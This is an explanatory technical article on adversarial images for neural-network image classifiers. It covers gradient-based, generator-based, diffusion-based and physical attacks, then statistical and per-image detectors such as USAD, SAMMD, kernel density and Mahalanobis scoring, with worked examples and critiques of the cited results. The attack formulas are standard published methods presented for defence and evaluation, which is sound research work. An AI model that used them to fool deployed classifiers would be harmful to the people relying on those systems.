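# Detecting adversarial images by training on forged perturbations

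## Adversarial images, detectors and how detection is scored

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". An adversarial image is a natural picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier returns the wrong label, though a person would usually notice nothing odd. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks in 2013. It worries people because such networks are now used in car autopilots, face recognition at cash machines and phones that unlock when they recognise their owner (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*).

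An adversarial detector is a separate program that labels incoming images, individually or as a set, as natural or adversarial before the classifier acts on them. Because attacks vary, a detector trained on one may miss another. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, propose training on artificial noise derived from a single simple attack, and report that the resulting detector recognises attacks absent from its training. How plausible this is depends a lot on how the attacks differ.

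### The perturbation and its budget

To a computer, a colour picture is a long list of numbers: the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. Call the list $x$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wrote the adversarial image as $x + \eta$, where $\eta$ is a second list of the same length holding the change to each number. This $\eta$ is the perturbation, or noise. The attacker has to keep it small, and the usual rule caps the largest single change:

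$$\hat{x} = x + \eta, \qquad \|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The symbol $\|\eta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest entry of $\eta$, ignoring its sign, and $\epsilon$ is the budget.

Wang and colleagues set the budget at 4/255 for most of their attacks. An ordinary digital photograph stores the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 4/255 means four steps up or down, about 1.6% of the range. In a photograph of a dog, 299 pixels square, one pixel in the fur might have the values 120 red, 96 green and 64 blue. The attacker may set the red anywhere from 116 to 124, the green from 92 to 100 and the blue from 60 to 68. The same limit applies at every pixel, so the attacker can adjust 268,203 values in all.

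Goodfellow and colleagues use a sum to explain why that is enough. Suppose part of the classifier multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size $m$. If the attacker changes every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$. If $\epsilon$ is 4/255 and the weights have size 0.01, the total for the 268,203 inputs of the dog photograph moves by about 42. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move it by less than 0.1. In their best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet, a classifier of the time, relabelled a picture of a panda as "gibbon" after a change no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

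### Attacks that follow the gradient

An attacker who knows the classifier can compute the right direction for each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, does it in one step. It relies on the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. FGSM leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture:

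$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss and $y$ is the correct label. The attacker runs the picture through the classifier, computes the loss, and uses backpropagation, which is also used in training, to get the gradient $\nabla_x J$. The gradient gives how fast the loss would rise as each pixel value increased. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so multiplying by $\epsilon$ and adding the result to the picture moves almost every value up or down by the full budget. Some values may then fall outside the range an image file can store, 0 to 255, so the attacker clips them to this range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

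This attack is crude but effective. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested it on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Even at the smallest budgets tested, the attack halved the share of images that the Inception v3 classifier labelled correctly.

FGSM measures the slope once, at the natural image, and assumes that the slope holds all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) measures it again after every small step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

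$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ (the projection) pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. The attacker starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats the step a fixed number of times. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of size 2 with the budget of 4. So the red value of 120 in the dog's fur might start at 123. If the gradient there is positive, the step takes it to 125, and the projection returns it to 124. At the new image the attacker computes a fresh gradient, which may well point the other way for this pixel, because the other 268,202 values have moved too.

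Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. That was a little optimistic about PGD as people usually run it, because Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of the standard version to its fixed step size and the usual choice of loss.

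Several other attacks turn up in tests of detectors, and most are small edits to the same loop.

- BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, takes repeated small FGSM steps from the natural image itself, with no random start.
- MIM, from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, steps along a running total of past gradients in place of the latest one.
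- DIM, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing some of the gradients.
- NIM, from Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, keeps MIM's running total but computes each gradient a jump further along, at the point towards which the total is already carrying the image.
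- AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size with two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack, and leaves the user nothing to tune.

MIM, DIM and NIM are designed for transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one classifier also fools another that the attacker has never seen. Dong and colleagues built adversarial images on Inception v3 and tested them on Inception v4. BIM fooled Inception v3 every time and Inception v4 22.8% of the time. FGSM fooled Inception v3 less often (72.3%) but Inception v4 more often (28.2%), apparently because BIM's many steps fit the image too closely to one network. MIM fooled Inception v3 every time and Inception v4 48.8% of the time.

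The differences among FGSM, PGD, BIM, MIM, DIM and NIM may matter less to a detector than what these attacks have in common. All six take the sign of a gradient, or of a running total of gradients, at every pixel, so the noise covers the whole image, background as well as subject. AutoAttack is more mixed because it includes Square Attack, which only queries the classifier and computes no gradient.

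### Attacks that generate the noise, and attacks on objects

CDA, a generator-based attack from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer et al., 2019), trains a second network, the generator, to turn natural images into adversarial ones. In each round, the generator alters a batch of images without any limit, a projection brings the results back within the budget, and a fixed classifier labels them. The attacker then updates the generator to raise the classifier's loss, which CDA computes by comparing the classifier's outputs on the altered and original images. After training, the attacker no longer needs the classifier and can make each new adversarial image with one run of the generator.

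*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) introduces TTP, a later attack by Naseer and others that tries to make a classifier choose a particular wrong label. Its generator learns from 50,000 source images and 1,300 images of the target class, and is trained to produce output that resembles the target class both overall and in how neighbouring examples relate to each other. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) introduces M3D, which targets classifiers the attacker can't inspect. The attacker trains a generator to fool two substitute classifiers while training those classifiers to disagree with each other as much as possible, because noise that fools both is more likely to fool a third.

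Two newer attacks use diffusion models, networks that produce realistic images by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Diff-Attack, which alters the model's compressed internal representation of the image (its latent space) and then uses the model to turn the result back into pixels. According to *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025), Diff-PGD keeps PGD's gradient steps but passes the image through a diffusion model during the attack, so that the result still looks like a natural photograph.

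According to Wang and colleagues, generator-based noise is uneven. It is strong along edges, in fine texture and on the salient object (the one that draws a viewer's eye), and faint in smooth areas and background. CDA is a partial exception, since they describe its noise as "more global". A detector trained to recognize evenly spread noise may therefore find little of it in images from the other four attacks.

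Physical attacks change an object in front of the camera. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone, and a large fraction still fooled the classifier. They contrast this with the printed eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues, which greatly change only the pixels they cover, whereas a digital attack with a budget may change every pixel slightly. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes such frames making a face recognition system return a wrong identity chosen by the attacker. Wang and colleagues test their detector on glasses, stickers and masks. All of these concentrate the noise in one conspicuous patch, and a per-pixel cap of 4/255 makes no sense for them.

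### Detection beside the other defences

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which puts adversarial images with their correct labels into the classifier's training data. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with FGSM on handwritten digits, where the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial training takes more computation because every training step includes a whole attack and robust networks have to be bigger. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) reports that Mądry's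 group enlarged theirs tenfold and ran between 7 and 100 attack steps. The group's best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, still got only 46% of images right under the strongest attacks they tried in 2017. Wang and colleagues add that adversarial training can lower accuracy on natural images.

Purification tries to remove any adversarial noise from each image before the classifier receives it. It doesn't change the classifier, but it can also smooth away the fine texture of natural images, which lowers accuracy on those images.

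Detection leaves the classifier and the image unchanged, but it adds processing time for every input. Wang and colleagues timed five detectors on 100 ImageNet images each, and the times ranged from 1.8 to 397 seconds. The slowest detector runs a diffusion model. Detection also produces false alarms, and someone has to decide what to do with flagged images, which adversarial training doesn't require.

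### What the attacker knows

A detector's results mean little unless we are told what the attacker knew. Wang and colleagues define a gray-box attacker as one who knows the classifier and can compute its gradients but knows nothing about the detector. A white-box attacker knows both and can look for an image that fools both at once.

Other papers use these terms differently. Most papers about attacks don't consider a detector, so they use "white-box" to mean full knowledge of the classifier, which would count as gray-box here. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines a gray-box attacker as one who needs the classifier only while training a generator. Akhtar and colleagues would drop the term "gray-box" and speak of white-box attacks with restricted knowledge.

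An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test, including any detector. Wang and colleagues misleadingly list AutoAttack among their adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein built it to run identically on every classifier, and it doesn't account for the detector unless someone adds the detector to its target. A detector's high score against AutoAttack in a gray-box test is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who has studied it, and such attackers have broken many published detectors.

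### Scores, error rates and rare attacks

Most detectors give each image a score, higher for images more likely to be adversarial, and flag the image if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of natural images that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Researchers often report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic, the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random natural one. Suppose three natural images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three adversarial images score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The adversarial image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs,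 so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, so two detectors with the same AUROC can differ in the way that matters most in practice. For example, a detector that scores 1% of natural images above every adversarial image and the other 99% below every adversarial image has an AUROC of 0.99, but it can't catch any attack without a false positive rate of at least 1%. A detector that scores 1% of adversarial images below every natural image and the rest above every natural image also has an AUROC of 0.99, but it can catch 99% of attacks with no false positives.

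When attacks are rare, even a detector with a 1% false positive rate can flag more natural images than adversarial ones. Suppose a detector catches 98% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of natural images, and one in every 1,000 images sent to the service it protects is adversarial. In a million images, it would flag about 980 of the 1,000 attacks and about 9,990 of the 999,000 natural images.

| | Adversarial | Natural | Total |
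|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 980 | 9,990 | 10,970 |
| Passed | 20 | 989,010 | 989,030 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 980 of the 10,970 alarms are real, about 9%. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, the balance that Wang and colleagues use, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Catching the 20 missed attacks would hardly change the 9%. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a tenth of its current value, for even half the alarms to be real.

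## Testing whether a set of images has been attacked

A single adversarial image can be hard to tell from a natural one, so some detectors test images in sets. An attack may be easier to detect across a set because the differences between individual photographs average out, while the effect of the attack doesn't. The defender keeps a reference set of natural images, collects incoming images (the queries) into a window of perhaps 50, and checks whether the two sets could have come from the same source.

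Statisticians call this a two-sample test. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $P$ for the distribution of natural images and $Q$ for the distribution the queries come from. The null hypothesis is that $P = Q$, so every query is natural. The alternative is that $P \neq Q$, which happens when some queries are adversarial. The defender computes a test statistic, a number that grows as the two sets become less alike, and flags the window if it exceeds a threshold. The power of the test is the share of attacked windows that it flags.

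### Measuring the distance between two sets

The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function $k(a, b)$ that gives the similarity of two items. The Gaussian kernel is

$$k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{s^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 when the items are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $s$ sets how quickly it falls. The squared MMD is then

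$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $Q$. The first two terms are the average similarity within each distribution, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, the terms cancel. With a Gaussian kernel the result is zero only in that case, so in principle MMD can pick up any difference at all.

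Suppose a single number stands for each image. The reference images are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the queries are 7 and 8, and the bandwidth is 2. The similarity between two points is 0.779 at distance 1, 0.368 at distance 2, 0.105 at distance 3 and 0.018 at distance 4. The ten pairs of reference points have an average similarity of 0.445. The two queries have a similarity of 0.779. The ten pairs that join a reference point to a query have an average similarity of 0.062. The estimate of the squared MMD is therefore 0.445 + 0.779 − 2 × 0.062 = 1.10.

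### Setting the threshold by shuffling

Whether 1.10 is large depends on the kernel and on how much the points vary, so no fixed threshold works. A permutation test gets the threshold from the data. The defender pools the seven numbers, treats two of them as the queries, and computes the squared MMD, repeating this for all 21 possible pairs. The real queries, 7 and 8, give the highest value. The pair 1 and 2 comes second, with 0.76, and some pairs, such as 1 and 8, give a value slightly below zero.

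If all seven numbers came from one distribution, the labels "reference" and "query" would be arbitrary, and each of the 21 splits would be equally likely to be the real one. The real split would then rank first one time in 21, so a defender who flags the window only when the real split ranks first has a false alarm rate of 4.8%, without needing to know the shape of the distribution.

With 50 reference images and 50 queries there are about $10^{29}$ splits, so Zhou and colleagues use 100 random shuffles. They limit false alarms to 5% and flag a window when no more than four shuffles give a value as high as the real one. In a natural window, the real value is equally likely to take any of 101 ranks, so it lands in the top five at most 5/101 of the time. The guarantee holds for any statistic, so researchers can replace MMD without losing it.

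The guarantee limits the false-alarm rate for each window separately, so a busy service will still get many false alarms, as it would with a detector of single images. Lowering the limit from 5% to 0.1% would cut false alarms about fiftyfold, but it requires at least 999 shuffles per window and makes the test more likely to miss attacks.

### Why early tests missed attacks

In 2017 maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) looked unpromising for detecting attacked sets of images. According to *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021), Grosse and others had proposed the MMD test for adversarial images, but Carlini and Wagner then found that it usually accepted adversarial and natural images as coming from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, which was puzzling because MMD is zero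 only when two distributions match. They traced the failure to how people had used the test, and their version, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), changes three things.

The early tests applied a Gaussian kernel to whole images. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 brightness values. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attack that moves every value by 8/255 moves the picture a distance of about 1.7, whereas two pictures that differ by a quarter of the range at every value are about 14 apart. So the attack hardly changes any of the similarities. It changes the inside of the classifier much more, since it has to change the label. SAMMD therefore compares features, the numbers that the classifier computes in a layer close to its output:

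$$k_\omega(x,y) = \left[(1-c)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y)) + c\right] q(x,y)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, $\kappa$ is a Gaussian kernel on the features, $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the images, and $c$ is a number between 0 and 1. Including $c$ and $q$ ensures that the MMD is still zero only when the distributions match.

The early tests also left the bandwidth untuned. SAMMD chooses $c$ and both bandwidths to maximise the squared MMD divided by its estimated standard deviation, because for large samples the power of the test rises with this ratio. To keep the test valid, the defender splits the reference images and the queries, tuning on one part and testing on the rest. This leaves fewer queries for the test, which matters when there are few to begin with.

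The last change deals with images that depend on one another. An attacker may make several adversarial versions of one photograph, and a permutation test assumes independent draws. Gao and colleagues made four versions of each CIFAR-10 test image with Square Attack. At a budget of 8/255 a standard measure of dependence was only about 2% higher than for natural images, and at 20/255 it was 14% higher. Even so, when both sets came from such dependent adversarial images, an ordinary MMD test declared them different more than 5% of the time. SAMMD replaces shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights:

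$$W_t = e^{-1/l}\,W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-e^{-2/l}}\;\epsilon_t$$

Each $\epsilon_t$ is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Each weight is correlated with the previous one, more strongly when $l$ is larger. Neighbouring images therefore get similar weights, which preserves the dependence that shuffling would destroy. With this change, the false alarm rate returned to about 5%.

In tests with 500 images and a budget of 8/255, SAMMD had the highest power of the methods compared on all six attacks, including FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. It also worked when the features came from a classifier other than the one under attack. These results show that natural and adversarial images have different distributions, which settles the question raised by the 2017 results. However, a defender would have to wait for a lot of images before running a test of this size.

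### Spread and sensitivity to noise

MMD detects attacks much less reliably when the window is small. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to classifier features, it flagged 91% of windows with 100 adversarial images, 78% of windows with 50, and 59% of windows with 20. They attribute the drop to the statistic itself, because MMD compares the average positions of two sets after the kernel has mapped them into a larger space, and this average is noisy when there are few images. In their measurements, adversarial sets were clearly more spread out than natural ones, but the MMD values of the two kinds of set largely overlapped.

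Their method, USAD (uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection), uses two other statistics. Variance discrepancy (VD) measures the spread of each set in the classifier's feature space and squares the difference:

$$V = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),f(x))] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),f(x'))], \qquad \mathrm{VD} = (V_P - V_Q)^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the features and $\ell$ is a Gaussian kernel. An item's similarity to itself is 1, so $V$ is 1 minus the average similarity of two different items. In the example with seven numbers, the spread is 0.555 for the reference points and 0.221 for the queries, so VD is about 0.11. If the queries were 101, 102, 103, 104 and 105, VD would be zero, because they would be spread exactly like the reference points. VD does not depend on where a set lies, which is what MMD measures best.

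Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) compares two sets of images by how their features vary when noise is added. An attack that changes an image only slightly often leaves it close to the boundary between two labels, where a little noise should change the features more than it would for a natural image. The defender makes 200 copies of each image, adds different faint random noise to each copy, and runs the copies through the classifier. The covariance matrix of the resulting features describes how much they vary and in which directions. PCD is the squared MMD between the reference set's matrices and the window's matrices. The expected perturbation score, a detector that tests images one at a time, also adds noise to each image many times.

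Zhou and colleagues built a toy classifier with two inputs to check that the two statistics measure different things. When they widened the spread of the queries, VD rose from 0.004 to 0.218 and PCD stayed at zero. When they moved the queries towards the boundary, PCD rose from zero to 1.64 and VD barely changed. VD's results on real attacks were consistent with this. With a budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM changed the spread most and VD detected it most often (79% of windows of 50), while AutoAttack changed the spread least and VD detected it least often (26%).

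USAD combines the two statistics into one number, $T^\top \Sigma^{-1} T$, where $T$ is the vector of VD and PCD and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix across pairs of natural sets. This formula gives less weight to a statistic that fluctuates a lot by chance and avoids counting the same evidence twice. Adding MMD as a third statistic reduced the power at 1/255 from 77% to 61%.

### Ten queries, and windows with few attacks

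Zhou and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with PGD on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255. In the headline result, each window held only ten queries, all adversarial, and USAD flagged every window in 1,000 trials. SAMMD flagged 29%, and the best competing method, which combines several MMD kernels, flagged 75%.

VD alone also scored 100% in this test, so adding PCD, which scored 49% alone, did not improve the result. The combination is more useful on other classifiers. With Wide ResNet-28 and 50 queries at the same budget, VD detected only 32% of PGD windows, while PCD detected 94% and USAD 96%. USAD still misses most attacks at very small budgets. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it detected 22% of PGD windows at 1/255 and 99% at 4/255.

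The size of USAD's improvement over SAMMD is less certain. For what looks like the same test (PGD, 4/255, 50 queries, ResNet-18), the paper gives SAMMD's power as 83% in one table and 56% in another. USAD's power is 100% in both, so its lead is 17 percentage points in the first table and 44 in the second.

In practice, a window will usually contain both adversarial and natural images. This table gives the share of windows flagged when some of the 50 queries are natural, again for PGD at 4/255 on CIFAR-10.

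| Adversarial images among 50 | SAMMD | PCD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 62% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 34% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 20% | 14% | 100% | 90% |
| 10 | 5% | 7% | 78% | 35% |
| 0 | 4% | 6% | 6% | 4% |

The bottom row is the false alarm rate, which stays near the 5% limit throughout. With ten adversarial images, USAD does much worse than VD alone because it also includes PCD, which is close to useless there.

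Longer windows help less when fewer of the queries are adversarial. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and 100 reference images. When 10% of the queries were adversarial, USAD's power rose from 65% with 50 queries to 96% with 1,000. When 5% were adversarial, it rose from 15% to 40%. At 1%, a window of 1,000 queries contains ten adversarial images, and USAD flagged only 7% of such windows, barely above its allowed false-alarm rate.

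This follows from their analysis, in which the test's power depends on the effective sample size, $nm/(n+m)$ for $n$ reference images and $m$ queries. If the adversarial share is halved, the effective sample size must be about four times as large to give the same power. With 100 reference images, going from 50 queries to 1,000 raises it only from 33 to 91, and it stays below 100 however many queries the window holds. By this rule, matching the 65% at half the adversarial share would take an effective sample size of about 133, so the defender would need more reference images as well as more queries.

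The method suits bursts of attacks better than isolated ones. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial and the attacks arrive at random, only about one in 20 windows of 50 images contains an adversarial image. With a single adversarial image among 50 queries, USAD's power was 5%, no better than its false alarm limit.

### What an alarm leaves open

The test doesn't show which images in a flagged window are adversarial, or how many there are. Zhou and colleagues show how to split VD and PCD into a contribution from each query, which would let a defender inspect the most suspicious images first. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover that ranking. They propose using the test as a monitor. After an alarm, the service could slow down traffic from the source, run a more expensive detector or ask a person to look. The test could also vet training data from outside suppliers, where rejecting a whole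 batch may be acceptable.

An alarm doesn't prove an attack, either. The null hypothesis is that the queries come from the same distribution as the reference set, and it can be false for harmless reasons, such as a new camera or a change of season. Zhou and colleagues tested one such change with CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of pictures in the same ten classes. PCD flagged 7.8% of these natural windows and VD flagged 9.8%, against a limit of 5%. After they raised the thresholds so that each statistic flagged only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 windows, both still caught more than 99% of PGD windows at 4/255. That is encouraging, but they used the harmless images to choose the new thresholds, and a defender can't collect examples of every harmless change in advance. CIFAR-10.1 is also a mild change, because its makers set out to imitate CIFAR-10.

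USAD goes back to shuffling, so its guarantee assumes that natural queries are independent of one another, which consecutive frames from one camera are not. It also needs access to the classifier's features, which the classifier's owner has but an outside auditor may not. For 50 queries on ImageNet, VD takes only 0.015 seconds and the full test 0.77 seconds. The detection results are all for attackers who ignored the test, and attacks aimed at its statistics lowered its power in small windows.

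### A statistical method that judges single images

*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025) uses the language of distributions but tests each image separately. It uses two copies of a classifier, one for ordinary images and one for images compressed with JPEG2000, which discards fine detail and some adversarial noise with it. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM, the first copy got 63% of labels right and the second got 82%.

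Before deployment, the defender builds a statistical profile of each class for both copies of the classifier. When a new image arrives, the defender makes a set of noisy versions of it. Each copy processes this set and produces a list of distances, one for each class profile. The detector's score is the distance between the two lists, which should be small for a natural image.

Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas report that the method caught between 97% and 100% of adversarial images for each of seven attacks on three datasets. Their evidence for few false positives is weaker. For CIFAR-10 they chose the threshold so that all the natural test images passed, which guarantees no false positives on those images. The ranking argument behind the permutation test still implies that if a threshold lies above the scores of 10,000 natural images, a new image from the same source should exceed it at most about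 once in 10,000 times. But this holds only if the 10,000 images were not used to build the class profiles, and the description of the method does not make clear whether they were. The threshold also had to rise from 5 on CIFAR-10 to 8.3 and 8.7 on the other two datasets, so a defender would have to reset it for each new kind of image. None of the seven attacks was designed to fool both copies of the classifier at once.

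## Scoring a single image

A detector that judges one image at a time must compute a score from that image alone, without averaging over a window. The score must differ between natural and adversarial images by more than it varies among natural ones. Most early scores came from inside the classifier, as SAMMD's features do. Later detectors use the pixels or a diffusion model trained on natural images.

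### Density among the classifier's features

Natural photographs fill a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel lists, and most random lists look like static. Researchers often picture natural images as lying on a thin curved surface in that space (a manifold), with a separate patch for each class. An attack changes the label without turning the dog into a cat, so Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that it pushes the image off the surface. Their detector compares the image's features with those of the class that the classifier has assigned to it:

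$$\hat K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} k\big(\phi(x),\phi(x_i)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the label that the classifier gives to $x$, $X_t$ is the set of training images with that label, $\phi$ gives the features in the last hidden layer, and $k$ is the Gaussian kernel. The result is the kernel density, the average Gaussian similarity between the features of $x$ and those of the images in $X_t$. Suppose the features are a single number, the five images in $X_t$ have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the bandwidth is 2. An image at 3 has a density of 0.66 and an image at 7 has a density of 0.10, so the image at 7 is more suspicious.

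On CIFAR-10, 70% of FGSM images had a lower density than the natural image they came from. The figure was 92% for C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for a small perturbation by numerical optimisation. But a defender doesn't have the original image, so has to use one threshold for all images.

Density is a poor way to detect an adversarial image when the attack moves it deep into the region of the wrong class, because an image close enough to the natural images of that class has a normal density. Feinman and colleagues followed a few handwritten digits through the steps of BIM and found that the density under the correct class fell while the density under the wrong class rose.

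### Uncertainty

For such cases Feinman and colleagues added a second signal, which relies on dropout. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. They left it on afterwards, ran each image through the classifier 50 times with different units off, and measured how much the outputs varied:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i^\top \hat y_i - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i\right)$$

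where $\hat y_i$ is the list of class probabilities from run $i$ and $T$ is the number of runs. As with PCD, the hope is that the attack stops just past the boundary between two labels. A few missing units can flip the answer there, so $U$ should be high.

But an attack doesn't have to stop at the decision boundary. When Feinman and colleagues ran BIM on CIFAR-10 and stopped it as soon as the label changed, 83% of the adversarial images had higher uncertainty than their originals. When they let it continue for a fixed number of steps, only 4% did. The longer run had pushed the images so far past the boundary that the classifier was less uncertain about them than about natural images.

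In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) trained an uncertainty detector on FGSM images and tested it on long-run BIM, where its AUROC was 0.03. A detector trained on long-run BIM reached 0.97. The signal was therefore very strong, but in the opposite direction from FGSM, and the defender could not have learned this from the FGSM images.

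Feinman and colleagues combined density and uncertainty with logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each input a weight. The combination reached an AUROC of 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on handwritten digits. In these tests they sensibly counted images with random noise as natural, since a detector could otherwise do well by flagging any kind of noise. They trained the combined detector on images from every attack in the test, so their description of the method as oblivious to the attack is true only of density or uncertainty used alone with a threshold.

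Another limitation, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), is that the detector works only with dropout networks, even though batch normalisation was giving better results in training at the time.

In *LiBRe*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021) get uncertainty from an ordinary trained classifier by making several copies of its last few layers. The copies share the rest of the network and are fine-tuned on different random portions of each training batch so that they become different. An image's score is the variance of each feature across the copies, summed over all features. If three copies give one feature the values 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, it contributes 0.01, and if they give it 1, 2 and 3, it contributes 1. Because LiBRe uses features instead of labels, it also works for face recognition and object detection.

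The copies won't necessarily disagree on adversarial images, so Deng and colleagues train them to. They change each pixel value by a random amount within a budget, without running any attack, and train the copies to give high variance on the result. They argue that this uniform noise includes every possible perturbation. Any perturbation within the budget could in principle be drawn, but in a picture with 268,203 values, a random draw will practically never resemble the noise of FGSM, and it has almost none of the same effect on the classifier. Whether training on random noise helps against real attacks therefore has to be tested experimentally.

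### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density treats every direction in feature space alike. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much natural images vary in each direction. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 within a class, another has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. An image 10 units from the class average in the first feature has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is unremarkable. An image 5 units from the average in the second has a squared distance of 25.

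*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies this to each layer $\ell$ of the classifier:

$$M_\ell(x) = \max_c \; -\left(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\right)^\top \Sigma_\ell^{-1}\left(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\right)$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ is the features at that layer, $\mu_{\ell,c}$ is their average over natural images of class $c$, and $\Sigma_\ell$ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. $M_\ell$ is minus the squared distance to the nearest class, so a very negative value is suspicious. Before the final measurement, the detector moves the image a small step towards that class, using the sign of the gradient as FGSM does. Logistic regression then combines the values from all layers, and it needs adversarial images to learn the weights.

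The formula treats the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that this assumption fits the form of a classifier's usual output layer. It also reports that the original work checked the assumption by assigning images to the nearest cloud, which classified them about as well as the output layer or better. This is reasonable evidence that the clouds have the right centres, but a detector depends more on their thin outer edges, where good classification is only weak evidence of a good fit.

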